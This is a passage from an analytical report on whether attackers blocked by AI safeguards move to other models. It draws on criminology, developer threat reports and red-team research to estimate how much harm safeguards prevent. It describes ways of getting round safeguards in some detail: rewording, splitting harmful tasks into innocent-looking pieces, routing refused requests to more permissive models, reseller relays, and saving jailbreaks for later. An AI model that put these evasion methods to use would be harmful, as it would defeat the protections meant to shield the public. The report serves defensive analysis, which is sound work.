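The number of attacks recovered even though most customers didn't return to the booters they had used before. Small new booters provided much of the new supply, a case of offender replacement among sellers. Their customers may have been a mix of displaced users and new ones.

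Vu and colleagues also ran the warning page shown to visitors at seized sites, so they could follow people from one site to another. Of about 653,000 internet addresses, a rough stand-in for visitors, 25% appeared at more than one seized site, evidently because people had gone looking for an alternative. The true share who looked for one is probably higher, because the logs don't include visits to booters that the police hadn't seized.

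Regular users of illegal markets seem even more willing to move. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2019) used Bitcoin records to study 24 unexpected closures of markets selling drugs, stolen cards and other illegal goods. They estimated how many recently active users would normally have returned to trade. Five days after a closure, the number trading on another market was 85% of that estimate. Total trade across the markets recovered in nine days on average.

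The 85% figure leaves out most casual customers. About 38% of users in the data made only one transaction, and they would rarely count as returning users. People who moved to another market had also traded a median of $3,883, compared with $387 for those who didn't.

Counting the people who give up can therefore greatly exaggerate how much activity stops. Suppose a closure affects 100 users. Fifty quit, and the other 50, who each trade ten times as much, move to another market. The closure has stopped half the users but only 9% of the trade.

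### What predicts displacement

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing names three main predictors of displacement: how motivated offenders are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and whether other opportunities are nearby.

Career criminals, people with addictions and people who want money are more likely than opportunists to keep going after being blocked. People who act from anger or another strong emotion are less likely to switch once the situation changes. Motivation can also be weaker than it looks. When police shut down street prostitution in one part of London, many of the women gave it up altogether because they had done it mainly as an easy way to make money.

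Offenders who do switch tend to choose something close to what they already know, because a new place or method takes time to learn and brings unknown risks. A British thief in 1973 could steal an older car with the skills he already had, and it might be parked in the same street. A German motorcycle thief who turned to cars, by contrast, had to break in before he could start the engine.

The Center advises police to predict displacement by asking which change would be easiest for the offender. Ease of switching also helps explain why the individual cases differ so much from the review averages. Most projects in the reviews left offenders with alternatives that took some effort, while steering locks and chip-and-PIN left very easy ones.

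### Why studies miss displacement

Displacement is probably more common than these reviews suggest. Offenders may move to places where researchers have no data, or to crimes that victims seldom report. Most studies cover only the area around a project. If half of 100 prevented burglaries move next door, researchers can easily see the change, but if those 50 spread across a city with 10,000 burglaries a year, the 0.5% increase can't be distinguished from ordinary fluctuations.

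Displacement can make a project look more effective than it is. *Step 49* gives the example of a scheme to protect women over 60 from purse theft, with middle-aged women as the comparison group. Suppose thefts from the older women fall from 100 to 60, while thefts from the middle-aged women rise from 100 to 120 because the thieves have switched targets. An evaluator who didn't suspect this would assume that thefts from older women would also have risen to 120 without the scheme, and would credit it with preventing 60 thefts when it prevented only 20 overall.

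People also sometimes mistake unrelated crime for displacement. After police closed a marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, some officers said the dealers had moved to a nearby corner. A closer look showed that the dealers on that corner were different people who sold heroin and had been there before the marijuana market opened. Similarly, if one company tightens its AI safeguards and misuse is then found on another company's model, that is weak evidence of displacement unless someone can show that the same people are responsible.

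### What carries over to AI misuse

None of these studies observed people misusing AI, so applying them to AI is inference. The three predictors also point in different directions.

Familiarity and opportunity suggest that people will often switch between models. Most chatbots work similarly, and someone refused by one can paste the same question into another within minutes. Alternatives are also easier to find than for booter customers, since AI companies advertise and booters have almost disappeared from search results. For people determined to get help, the dark-market result is probably a better guide than the reviews of street crime.

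Blocked users are more likely to give up if they are weakly motivated or know little about the alternatives. Some people who ask for harmful help are curious, angry or acting on impulse, and a refusal may be enough to stop them. Others won't know that a different model would answer, or may fear that the company will report them. That fear could produce a diffusion of benefits. British police tried to create such fear among booter customers by setting up fake booters that warned people who registered, and Vu and colleagues found that forum users had become more worried about arrest. An AI company known to ban accounts for weapons questions might also deter some fraud.

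But the people who give up may be the least dangerous. If 80% of blocked users never try again, the safeguard may still have prevented far less than 80% of the harm, because the remaining 20% could include nearly everyone with a serious plan.

The table shows how the evidence applies to some of the things a blocked AI user might do next. The last column is based on judgement rather than measurement.

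| Move | Type of displacement | Closest evidence | How likely it seems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the request | Tactical | No close match | Very likely, because another try costs almost nothing |
| Switch to another hosted model | Spatial | Dark markets | Likely for determined users, less so for casual ones |
| Download an open-weight model | Spatial and tactical | Booters and dark markets | Less likely for novices, who may not know how |
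| Switch to a similar kind of harm, such as from one fraud to another | Offence | Payment cards | Likely if it pays about as well |
| Switch to a very different kind of harm, such as from explosives to biology | Offence | Helmet laws, metal detectors | Unlikely for most people, but possible for organised groups |

For the last row, the helmet laws suggest that few people will switch to something that needs different skills. The terrorism studies suggest that a committed group may switch if the alternative serves the same purpose. However, an armed group already has most of the skills it needs for kidnapping and assassination, but would need new ones to grow a pathogen. The move from hijacking to kidnapping is therefore weak evidence that a group would turn from bombs to biological weapons, even with an AI model to help it learn.

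The steering locks also bear on the case for a common minimum of safeguards among developers. Strong safeguards on only some models resemble steering locks in Britain in 1973, when thieves could choose a car without one. Similar safeguards on every hosted model would be closer to the German law. Open-weight models would still be available, like Britain's older cars without locks, but downloaded copies don't wear out as those cars did.

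British post offices put up barriers against robbers. Some robbers switched to sledgehammers, with little success, because the barriers also withstood methods that nobody had used before. *Step 49* calls this a broad-spectrum measure. An AI filter that recognises harmful content in an answer, however the user asked for it, would protect against rewording in the same way.

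## What records of AI misuse show about attackers changing models

AI developers publish threat reports about the misuse they find and stop. These reports contain a few clear cases of attackers who moved to another model because its safeguards were weaker, and more cases of attackers who kept trying the same model. They don't show how often blocked attackers move.

The best evidence that safeguards drive attackers to other models comes from cases in which the developer saw an attacker get refused and then go elsewhere. An attacker who used several models at once may have done so because each could do something the others couldn't. If an attacker appeared only on a weakly protected model, it's hard to tell whether a stronger safeguard drove them there.

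### Attackers who went elsewhere after a refusal

The clearest case comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, wanted to collect a leading American model's answers about hacking and train their own model on them. They tried Fable first but gave up on it because its cyber safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Anthropic reports that they chose these two expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker.

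One of the two replacements was an older model from the same company. A developer that strengthens safeguards only on its newest model can therefore push attackers towards its other products. However, Zhipu isn't a typical attacker, because it builds AI models and can compare safeguards much better than most criminals can. It also needed a large supply of answers rather than help with one plan.

A biology case shows how software can switch models automatically. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that let dozens of life scientists use AI models while in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. The platform's developers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would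 refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The developers then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a question Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Anthropic could see this because the developers had used Claude to write much of the code. Anthropic doesn't report whether the other models gave useful answers, and doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm.

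Criminologists expect people to give up more often when they know little about the alternatives. On a platform like this, that knowledge doesn't matter, because a scientist doesn't need to know which model has weaker safeguards, or even that a switch has happened.

In another case, the attacker carried on after ChatGPT refused to help, but nobody knows what they used instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped asking. At the end of the month, the same user asked for help polishing a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead. OpenAI found matching posts online that its models didn't seem to have written.

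The user also claimed that teams in their province had experimented with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, and the staff may have written the campaign plan themselves. Until the user came back with the report, OpenAI would have had reason to think, based on its records, that the refusal had worked.

The campaign had little success, and none of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views. This is only weak evidence that the refusal made the campaign worse, because many influence operations that got help from ChatGPT or Claude also failed to find an audience.

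### Attackers who stayed with the same model

Many attackers respond to a refusal by asking again. Claude refused to write a weekly report for Chinese police on suppressing unrest, but after another prompt it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". A company selling election manipulation in Malaysia negotiated milder wording after Claude identified one document as political defamation, then carried on.

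Others divide the work into harmless-looking pieces. An Iranian malware developer used free accounts across 16 organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread the work over smaller sessions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking group that asked for ordinary pieces of code after ChatGPT refused its direct requests. The group probably assembled the pieces into malware elsewhere.

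A refusal can reduce the harm even when the attacker keeps using the same model. The operator of a Russian influence campaign in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator settled for stories that cited anonymous sources.

Attackers also come back after bans. After Anthropic closed nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using to copy Claude's abilities, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts. "Stop News", a Russian influence operation that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024, was using ChatGPT again in 2025. Some attackers don't need accounts of their own. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

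These cases outnumber the ones in which an attacker left, but that doesn't prove staying is more common. A developer can see someone reword a request or open a new account, but it finds out that an attacker has left only if there is some trace of the move.

### Attackers who chose a well-protected model

Attackers don't always go where safeguards are weakest. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese influence operations that used VPNs to get around the company's block on users in China. They could have run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers, with no foreign company watching. OpenAI says it can't tell why they preferred its models.

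One possible reason is that ChatGPT did most of what they asked, so they had little need to switch to another model. It refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident, but it did write comments that blamed data centres for high electricity prices and looked like ordinary political opinion.

A model's ability probably matters to attackers too. The virologists' platform went to a lot of trouble to reach American models, although it could have used only models available locally. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried and failed to get into an unreleased Claude model in more than a dozen ways, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. A weaker model is less useful to attackers like these, so blocking them on the best model can reduce their uplift even if they switch to another.

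The case of a bird-flu researcher provides some evidence of this. In May 2026, Anthropic found that the researcher, who was in a country it doesn't serve, had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. All the messages went to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that the models had mostly given clerical help and that a more capable one would have helped substantially more.

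Anthropic concludes that its safeguards forced the researcher to use weaker models. That is plausible, because its classifiers block this kind of work on the stronger ones. But Anthropic doesn't describe any attempt by the researcher to use a stronger model. The one switch it does describe, from Sonnet 4 to Haiku 4.5, happened because Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. The researcher could also have stayed on weaker models because of cost or habit.

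### Services that choose the model for their customers

Some people who misuse AI never choose a model, because they buy a service from someone who has already chosen one. In August 2025, Anthropic described a shop for stolen payment cards, a romance-scam bot and services that create synthetic identities, all built with AI. The scam bot ran on the messaging app Telegram, and other scammers used it to write messages to their victims.

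Resellers provide more general access. One account that Anthropic investigated turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer took about an hour to draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research. The classifiers didn't block this request, which was about weakening a virus.

When the operator of such a service changes models, all its customers move together. If a relay has 50 customers and only the operator knows which models are permissive, a refusal can still lead the operator to move all 50 to another model. Closing the relay can also block all 50, at least until they find another relay.

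Customers may not know which model they are using. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. In ten days, Moonshot forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests meant for its own Kimi models. One came from a user, probably linked to the Chinese military according to Anthropic, who wanted to analyse surveillance footage of a single person. Someone who switches from Claude to Kimi after a refusal could therefore end up using Claude again.

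### Several models at once

Attackers often combine models, but they usually seem to do so for convenience or ability. The first four operations below come from Anthropic's September 2026 report, and the last comes from OpenAI's October 2025 report.

| Operation | Work done by Claude or ChatGPT | Work done by other models |
|---|---|---|
| Dating-app scam run from China | Conversations as fake people | Suggested replies for paid staff, edited profile pictures |
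| Phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Software design and engineering | Ran inside the finished system |
| Chinese software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | Software design and engineering | Connected to the finished software on an internal network |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Headlines, stories and image descriptions | Probably made the images |
| "Stop News" | Video scripts and descriptions | Probably made the videos |

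Neither the Bangladeshi operator's case nor the dating-app studio's shows that a safeguard drove anyone to another model. The operator needed another model because Claude can't generate images. The studio gave simpler tasks to a small model and used Claude for about 2.4 million messages in two weeks, in which over 4,700 fake people talked to at least 25,000 real ones.

The Malian system shows a different limit on what a developer can do. It could monitor about 25 million SIM cards, and it ran entirely on local computers with local models. Anthropic's ban on the engineer stopped further work with Claude but did not affect the system already in use.

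### Research on combining strong and weak models

Experiments show that attackers could gain a lot by dividing work between a capable, well-protected model and a weaker one that doesn't refuse. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), using 300 requests for working code with a deliberate security flaw. GPT-4 judged the results. Claude 3 Opus never succeeded on its own, because it refused.

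| Weaker model | Success alone | Success with Claude 3 Opus | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.3% | 42.7% | 39.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 49.7% | 25.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 31.3% | 6.0 |

The gain was largest when the weak model could do the harmful part of the work but rarely the whole task, and smaller when it could already do much of the task. As open-weight models improve, attackers may therefore succeed more often and depend less on the protected model, at least for tasks that don't get harder.

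Attackers may not need the best protected model either. Combining Llama 2 70B with Claude 3 Haiku raised the success rate to 39.0%, almost as high as combining it with the much more capable Opus. If a developer reserves its strongest safeguards for its top model, attackers could still get most of the benefit from a weaker one.

All these models are now old, and the tasks were quite easy. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) used 50 biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and well-protected ones usually refused. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly. The best ordinary jailbreak in the test raised that to 18.7%, and splitting the work between GPT-5 and a small open-weight model raised it to 50.6%.

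Splitting had much less of an advantage over jailbreaks on models that were easier to jailbreak. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, splitting reached 82.0%, while the best jailbreaks reached 88.7%. Stronger refusals may therefore make splitting more attractive relative to jailbreaks. But the questions were multiple-choice, so some correct answers came from guessing, and a correct answer doesn't show that someone could succeed in a laboratory.

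Brown and colleagues suggest monitoring each user's requests together rather than one at a time. This could catch someone who sends all the pieces from one account. It would be less effective against the Bangladeshi operator, who rotated through 29 accounts, unless the developer could link the accounts.

The biology platform is the case in the threat reports most similar to this research, because its developers sent requests to different models based on which requests each would refuse. However, the platform passed on whole requests, and Anthropic doesn't say that it split them into harmless and harmful parts.

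### Violence, weapons and sexual images

A safeguard won't push an attacker to another model if his requests never trigger it. In January 2025, a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel, killing one person and injuring seven. According to press reports cited by Brown and colleagues, he had asked ChatGPT questions such as how fast ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A hobbyist could have asked either question, and nothing in their account suggests that ChatGPT refused him or that he tried another model.

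Conventional weapons work can be easier to recognise. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic blocked many of the group's requests, but some got through because the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. It had also built simulation tools that work offline, so it could continue some of the work after Anthropic banned it.

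Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. It hasn't reported what happened to this kind of misuse afterwards, or whether the people it blocked went to other models.

There is even less evidence on whether attackers switch models to make sexual images. Jones and colleagues found that combining a protected image model with an open-weight one produced explicit images much more often than using either alone, so attackers have a reason to combine them. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report* that there is little systematic data on how common non-consensual intimate images are. Without such data, it's hard to tell whether restricting one image tool prevents abuse or moves it to another.

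### Saving jailbreaks for later models

An attacker with a strong jailbreak might also save it for a more capable AI model. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that this could make current safeguards look stronger than they are. It supports this with a simple model rather than evidence that anyone is saving jailbreaks.

In the model, a jailbreak has a half-life of h months, after which there is an even chance that it no longer works. The value of using it rises by one unit each time AI capabilities double, which takes τ months. If the attacker waits for Δ months, the expected value is:

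2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

This is highest when the wait is h ÷ ln 2 − τ, or zero if that number is negative. The essay takes τ to be about 4.3 months, from METR's estimate of how quickly AI systems are becoming able to complete longer tasks. That gives:

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best time to wait | Expected value compared with immediate use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4 months | 1.2 times |
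| 12 months | 13 months | 1.9 times |
| 5 years | Almost 7 years | 7.8 times |

METR has since lowered its estimate to about 3.6 months, which would make waiting slightly more attractive. The half-life of secret jailbreaks matters much more, but nobody knows it. For comparison, the essay uses a five-year estimate for secret software vulnerabilities. It's hard to imagine a criminal waiting seven years for a larger profit. The model probably overestimates attackers' patience because it leaves out their need for money now, the risk of arrest and competition from other attackers.

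In the one relevant case in Anthropic's report, the attacker used its jailbreaks rather than saving them. A company trying to extract Claude's private reasoning tested over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, and then used the successful ones in a larger attack. But a company racing to train its next model has little reason to wait. A government agency might be more patient, and a jailbreak it never uses won't appear in any threat report.

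### What developers can't see

None of these threat reports gives a displacement rate, meaning the share of blocked attackers who continue elsewhere. A developer can't calculate one from its own records. Suppose it blocks 1,000 people, of whom 100 reword their requests, 300 download an open-weight model and 600 give up. The developer sees 100 people try again and 900 disappear, which is also what it would see if all 900 had switched to another model.

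Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and recorded nearly 14,000 separate actions. The data show in detail what people did with Claude before the ban, but even a dataset this large doesn't show what they did with other companies' models afterwards.

Some activity is hidden even when it passes through a developer's model. The biology platform used a service that did not store its users' conversations, so Anthropic learned about the switching mainly from the developers' own accounts. Models running on an attacker's computer leave no record with any company.

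Threat reports also focus on unusual cases. Anthropic describes the cases in its reports as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. State agencies and large criminal operations are probably overrepresented, and they have more money, skill and motivation to switch models than an ordinary user who meets a refusal. The share of reported cases that involve switching is therefore a poor estimate of how often people switch.

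The reports are also poor evidence on whether attackers move between harm domains. None of the cases described here involves someone who was refused help in one domain, such as biology, and then turned to another, such as explosives. Such a move would be hard to notice, because developers usually ban an account when they find serious misuse, and the next attempt may come from an account they can't connect to the first. Some attackers work in several domains at once. One Iranian account was used both to track American warships and to design software for mass surveillance, so banning it interrupted both projects.

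Developers can learn more about how attackers move between models by comparing records. After Anthropic published its findings on an influence operation in 2025, OpenAI discovered that the operation had links to an actor it had disrupted in 2024. The actor may have moved to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT, or may have used both all along. In Kenya, a tip from OpenAI about an offender who had returned to OpenAI's platform led Anthropic to a political influence campaign on Claude. If companies routinely shared the dates of refusals and bans as well as the identities behind them, they could begin to tell which attackers had switched models and which had used several from the start.

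## Estimating and checking how much harm a stronger safeguard prevents

Developers have to decide which safeguards are worth strengthening without knowing what share of the people they block will keep trying elsewhere. Before strengthening a safeguard, a developer can estimate how much harm the change will prevent, allowing for those people. The developer can then compare misuse reports from before and after the change to see whether the estimate was roughly right.

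### Counting the harm that moves

The estimate has three parts:

net harm prevented = harm prevented on this model − harm moved elsewhere + harm prevented by diffusion

Suppose 100 people a year try to use a model for one kind of harm, and each has a 10% chance of success. On average, they cause 10 harms. The developer then strengthens the safeguard, and they respond like this:

| Response | People | Chance of success | Expected harms |
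|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 40 | 0% | 0 |
| Keep trying on this model | 30 | 1% | 0.3 |
| Move to another model | 30 | 6% | 1.8 |
| Total | 100 | | 2.1 |

Total harm falls by 7.9. Harm involving the developer's own model falls by 9.7, but 1.8 of those harms still occur using someone else's model. If account bans also prevented 0.5 equally serious harms in other domains, total harm would fall by 8.4.

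If all 100 people moved to another model on which they were just as likely to succeed, they would still cause 10 harms. The safeguard would have prevented none of them, even though the developer would see misuse of its own model fall to zero.

The estimate depends heavily on how many people move and how often they succeed afterwards. The next table shows the net harm prevented if 30 people stay at 1% and the other 70 either move or give up.

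| People who move | 2% success elsewhere | 6% success elsewhere | 10% success elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| 30 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| 70 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 2.7 |

The developer would see a fall of 9.7 in all nine cases.

A developer can estimate roughly how often attackers would succeed elsewhere by running its red-team tests on competing and open-weight models. The results also give a minimum for the harm its safeguard prevents. For example, if 100 attackers would cause 10 harms without the safeguard, and all of them move to the best alternative, where each has a 6% chance of success, they cause 6 harms and the safeguard still prevents 4. Calculating this minimum doesn't require guessing how many attackers move, but it assumes that they stick to the same kind of harm.

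If some attackers switch to a deadlier kind of harm, the developer has to weight each harm by its severity. In the first example, the gain would disappear if the harms caused by those who switched were about 5.4 times as bad as the original ones. Attackers who give up on AI may also continue without it. If the 40 who gave up each had a 2% chance of success using books and search engines, they would cause 0.8 harms on average, and the net gain would fall from 7.9 to 7.1.

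### From red-team time to expected harm

A developer needs some basis for numbers like 10% and 1%. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes an "uplift model", which turns the time attackers lose to safeguards into an estimate of expected harm.

The red team works through a set of harmful requests that experts chose to represent one route to harm. The developer records how long each red-teamer takes and grades the answers from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as an unguarded model would give. This produces a curve of requests answered against time spent. The developer adds a time penalty instead of banning accounts, because bans would leave red-teamers less time to look for jailbreaks. The penalty is based on how long a separate team needs to get around the identity checks.

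The risk in a year is:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from each success, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is their chance of success after time t. The developer calculates this once for a world with its guarded model and once for a world without the model. The difference is the model's uplift. (Clymer and colleagues print the unguarded model's curve in the formula for the second case, but their definitions include a separate curve for no assistant, which is evidently what they mean.)

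In this model, safeguards work by slowing attackers down. Suppose an attacker can make Q useful requests a week to an unguarded model, and getting around the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) weeks. Then:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

For example, if safeguards add eight weeks to a task that would take someone four weeks with an unguarded model, that person has the same chance of success after 12 weeks as they would have had after four, but many people will have quit by then.

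The figures below are invented, for safeguards that triple the time everything takes.

| Time the attacker will spend | People | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded model | Success with guarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 12 weeks | 30 | 0.5% | 6% | 1% |
| 36 weeks | 10 | 4% | 20% | 6% |
| Expected successes | | 0.55 | 4.4 | 0.9 |

The unguarded model adds 3.85 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.35, so the safeguards remove 91% of the uplift. If each success does $1 billion of damage, the guarded model still adds $350 million a year in expected harm.

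#### Which inputs are guesses

Red-teaming directly measures only one of the seven inputs, the time lost to safeguards. Experts have to judge the number of attempts, the damage per success, the time attackers will spend and their chance of success without assistance. They also estimate the chance of success with an unguarded model and the number of useful requests per week, but can base those estimates on tests of what the model can do. Clymer and colleagues call the result a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

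The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply the risk equally in every scenario, so the 91% would be the same with 10 attempts a year or 1,000. A developer can therefore compare two safeguards in the same domain without knowing how many people are trying. But it needs the number of attempts and the damage per success to compare biology with fraud or to show that the risk is below a fixed limit.

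The measured input can also go out of date. A specialist may need weeks to find a jailbreak that a novice can later copy from a forum in minutes. In the safety case, the red team therefore keeps working after release and can search for published jailbreaks or buy them on black markets, as attackers might. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly appeared. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because attempts take so long. A developer that responds within a month would act before then.

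They acknowledge that this argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly. Such harms probably include most fraud, so the method suits biology better than many of the less protected domains.

#### Adding displacement

The uplift model doesn't account for attackers moving to another model. The simplest way to include this is to replace the "no assistant" column with each group's chance of success using the best alternative model. If those chances are 0.5%, 4% and 12%, all three groups do better by leaving the guarded model, and the expected number of successes is 2.7 a year. The safeguards then reduce successes from 4.4 to 2.7 a year. That prevents 1.7, about half of the 3.5 in the original calculation.

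The guarded model now adds no harm beyond what attackers could do anyway, so it easily stays below the developer's limit. A developer could therefore pass its safety case because a competitor's safeguards are poor. The developer should report both how much risk its model adds and how much harm its safeguards prevent.

When people switch harm domains, a developer should count them in the new domain's estimate. In the uplift model, that means adding them to the number of attempts, which is otherwise held fixed.

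### When open-weight models catch up

A common objection is that safeguards become pointless once an open-weight model can do the same things. This is nearly right in the net-harm calculation, because determined attackers can switch with little or no loss and may even save money. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that a long simulated attack cost $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, and the two models got about equally far.

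The usual reply is that safeguards create an adaptation buffer, the time people have to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains that this time is limited because something that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming computer within a couple of years. Nuclear weapons are easier to control because they require enriched uranium, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* also points out.

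How much harm the delay prevents depends on when defenders start building defences. Suppose misuse of an unguarded model causes two harms a month, defences that would halve this take six months to build, and an open-weight model catches up after six months. For simplicity, assume the safeguards stop all misuse until then.

| | Harms in months 1–6 | Harms in months 7–12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
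| No safeguards, defenders start at once | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Safeguards, defenders wait for the open-weight model | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Safeguards, defenders start at once | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Half of the 12 harms that the safeguards could prevent depend on defenders using the time.

The objection is therefore strongest in domains where open-weight models are already good enough, such as writing phishing emails. The reply holds only if the leading hosted models have a real lead over open-weight models, all of them have similar safeguards, and people can finish building defences before the lead runs out.

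#### The buffer in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity provides the best test so far. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattack tools by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

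Defenders therefore had about four months. They may have kept some of their lead after that, because Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 at the level of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, slightly before Mythos Preview.

Finding a vulnerability protects people only once it is fixed. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that the new models have sped up discovery but not repair, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that many systems stay unpatched for months or years. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could use published Firefox fixes to attack the browser before users had received the update.

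Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, argue that the delay will be wasted unless governments and companies decide which defenders need help first, turn the models into usable tools, and get those tools to organisations such as hospitals and water utilities. Project Glasswing mostly included large American firms, which needed the least help. Meanwhile, the delay keeps useful models from the public and makes developers' claims about them harder to check.

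Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that the delay prevented a disaster. Lambert had argued that an open-weight Mythos in April would have caused more incidents but been "more or less fine", because little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3 came out. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October made Lambert nervous about that view, but Lambert still largely held it.

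Neither the quiet month nor the wave of disclosures settles the question. Many disclosures could mean that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do. The month could also have been quiet because the buffer worked. GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months looking for flaws, while a model leaked in April would have arrived before they started.

#### The buffer in biology

A delay of several months probably achieves less in biology. Useful preparations, in Toner's account, include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing antivirals that work against many viruses. Some of these take years, so defenders would have to start before a dangerous ability appears. Better forecasting would help them start early enough, and Toner counts it as a second way to lengthen the buffer.

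Toner also accepts that the buffer could fail if AI advances too quickly, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much more capable.

### Defences outside the model

Some critics think developers put too much effort into safeguards on the model. The essay *AI safety is not a model property* argues that defences against misuse should mainly sit outside the model, because a model often lacks the information needed to tell whether a request is harmful. A phishing email may look like any other work email, and the malicious part is the page it links to. To reliably avoid writing such emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. Spam filters and lists of dangerous links can check the link instead.

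This argument is convincing for phishing and for much other dual-use work. The essay makes an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. It also supports reviewing an account's requests together, as Brown and colleagues suggest.

The essay is less convincing on biology, where it argues that information about making pathogens is already easy to find and that the hard part is laboratory work. More recent evidence suggests that models add to what people can find themselves. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. A written protocol is still far from a weapon, but the result is a good reason to keep safeguards on the model as well.

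The main advantage of defences outside the model is that attackers can't avoid them by changing models. In the net-harm calculation, a stronger safeguard prevents none of the 10 harms if everyone it blocks moves to an equally useful model, but a spam filter that halves the success rate still prevents five. Attackers may still switch to other crimes, as British card fraudsters did.

The two kinds of defence also work well together. In the first example, the stronger safeguard left 2.1 harms, and halving the success rate would reduce that to about 1. Clymer and colleagues note that their uplift model can include outside defences as a lower chance of success or less damage per success. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) recommend this kind of adaptation as a complement to changing the model.

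### Checking the result afterwards

Criminologists have a simple way to check whether a prevention measure moved crime elsewhere. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *The geographical movement of a crime*, describe a measure called the weighted displacement quotient, which they developed for burglary schemes. It needs counts from before and after the change in three categories:

- target (A): where the new measure applies
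- buffer (B): where blocked offenders would be most likely to go
- control (C): somewhere that neither the measure nor the displaced offenders should affect

If 0 means before and 1 means after, the quotient is:

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) ÷ (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

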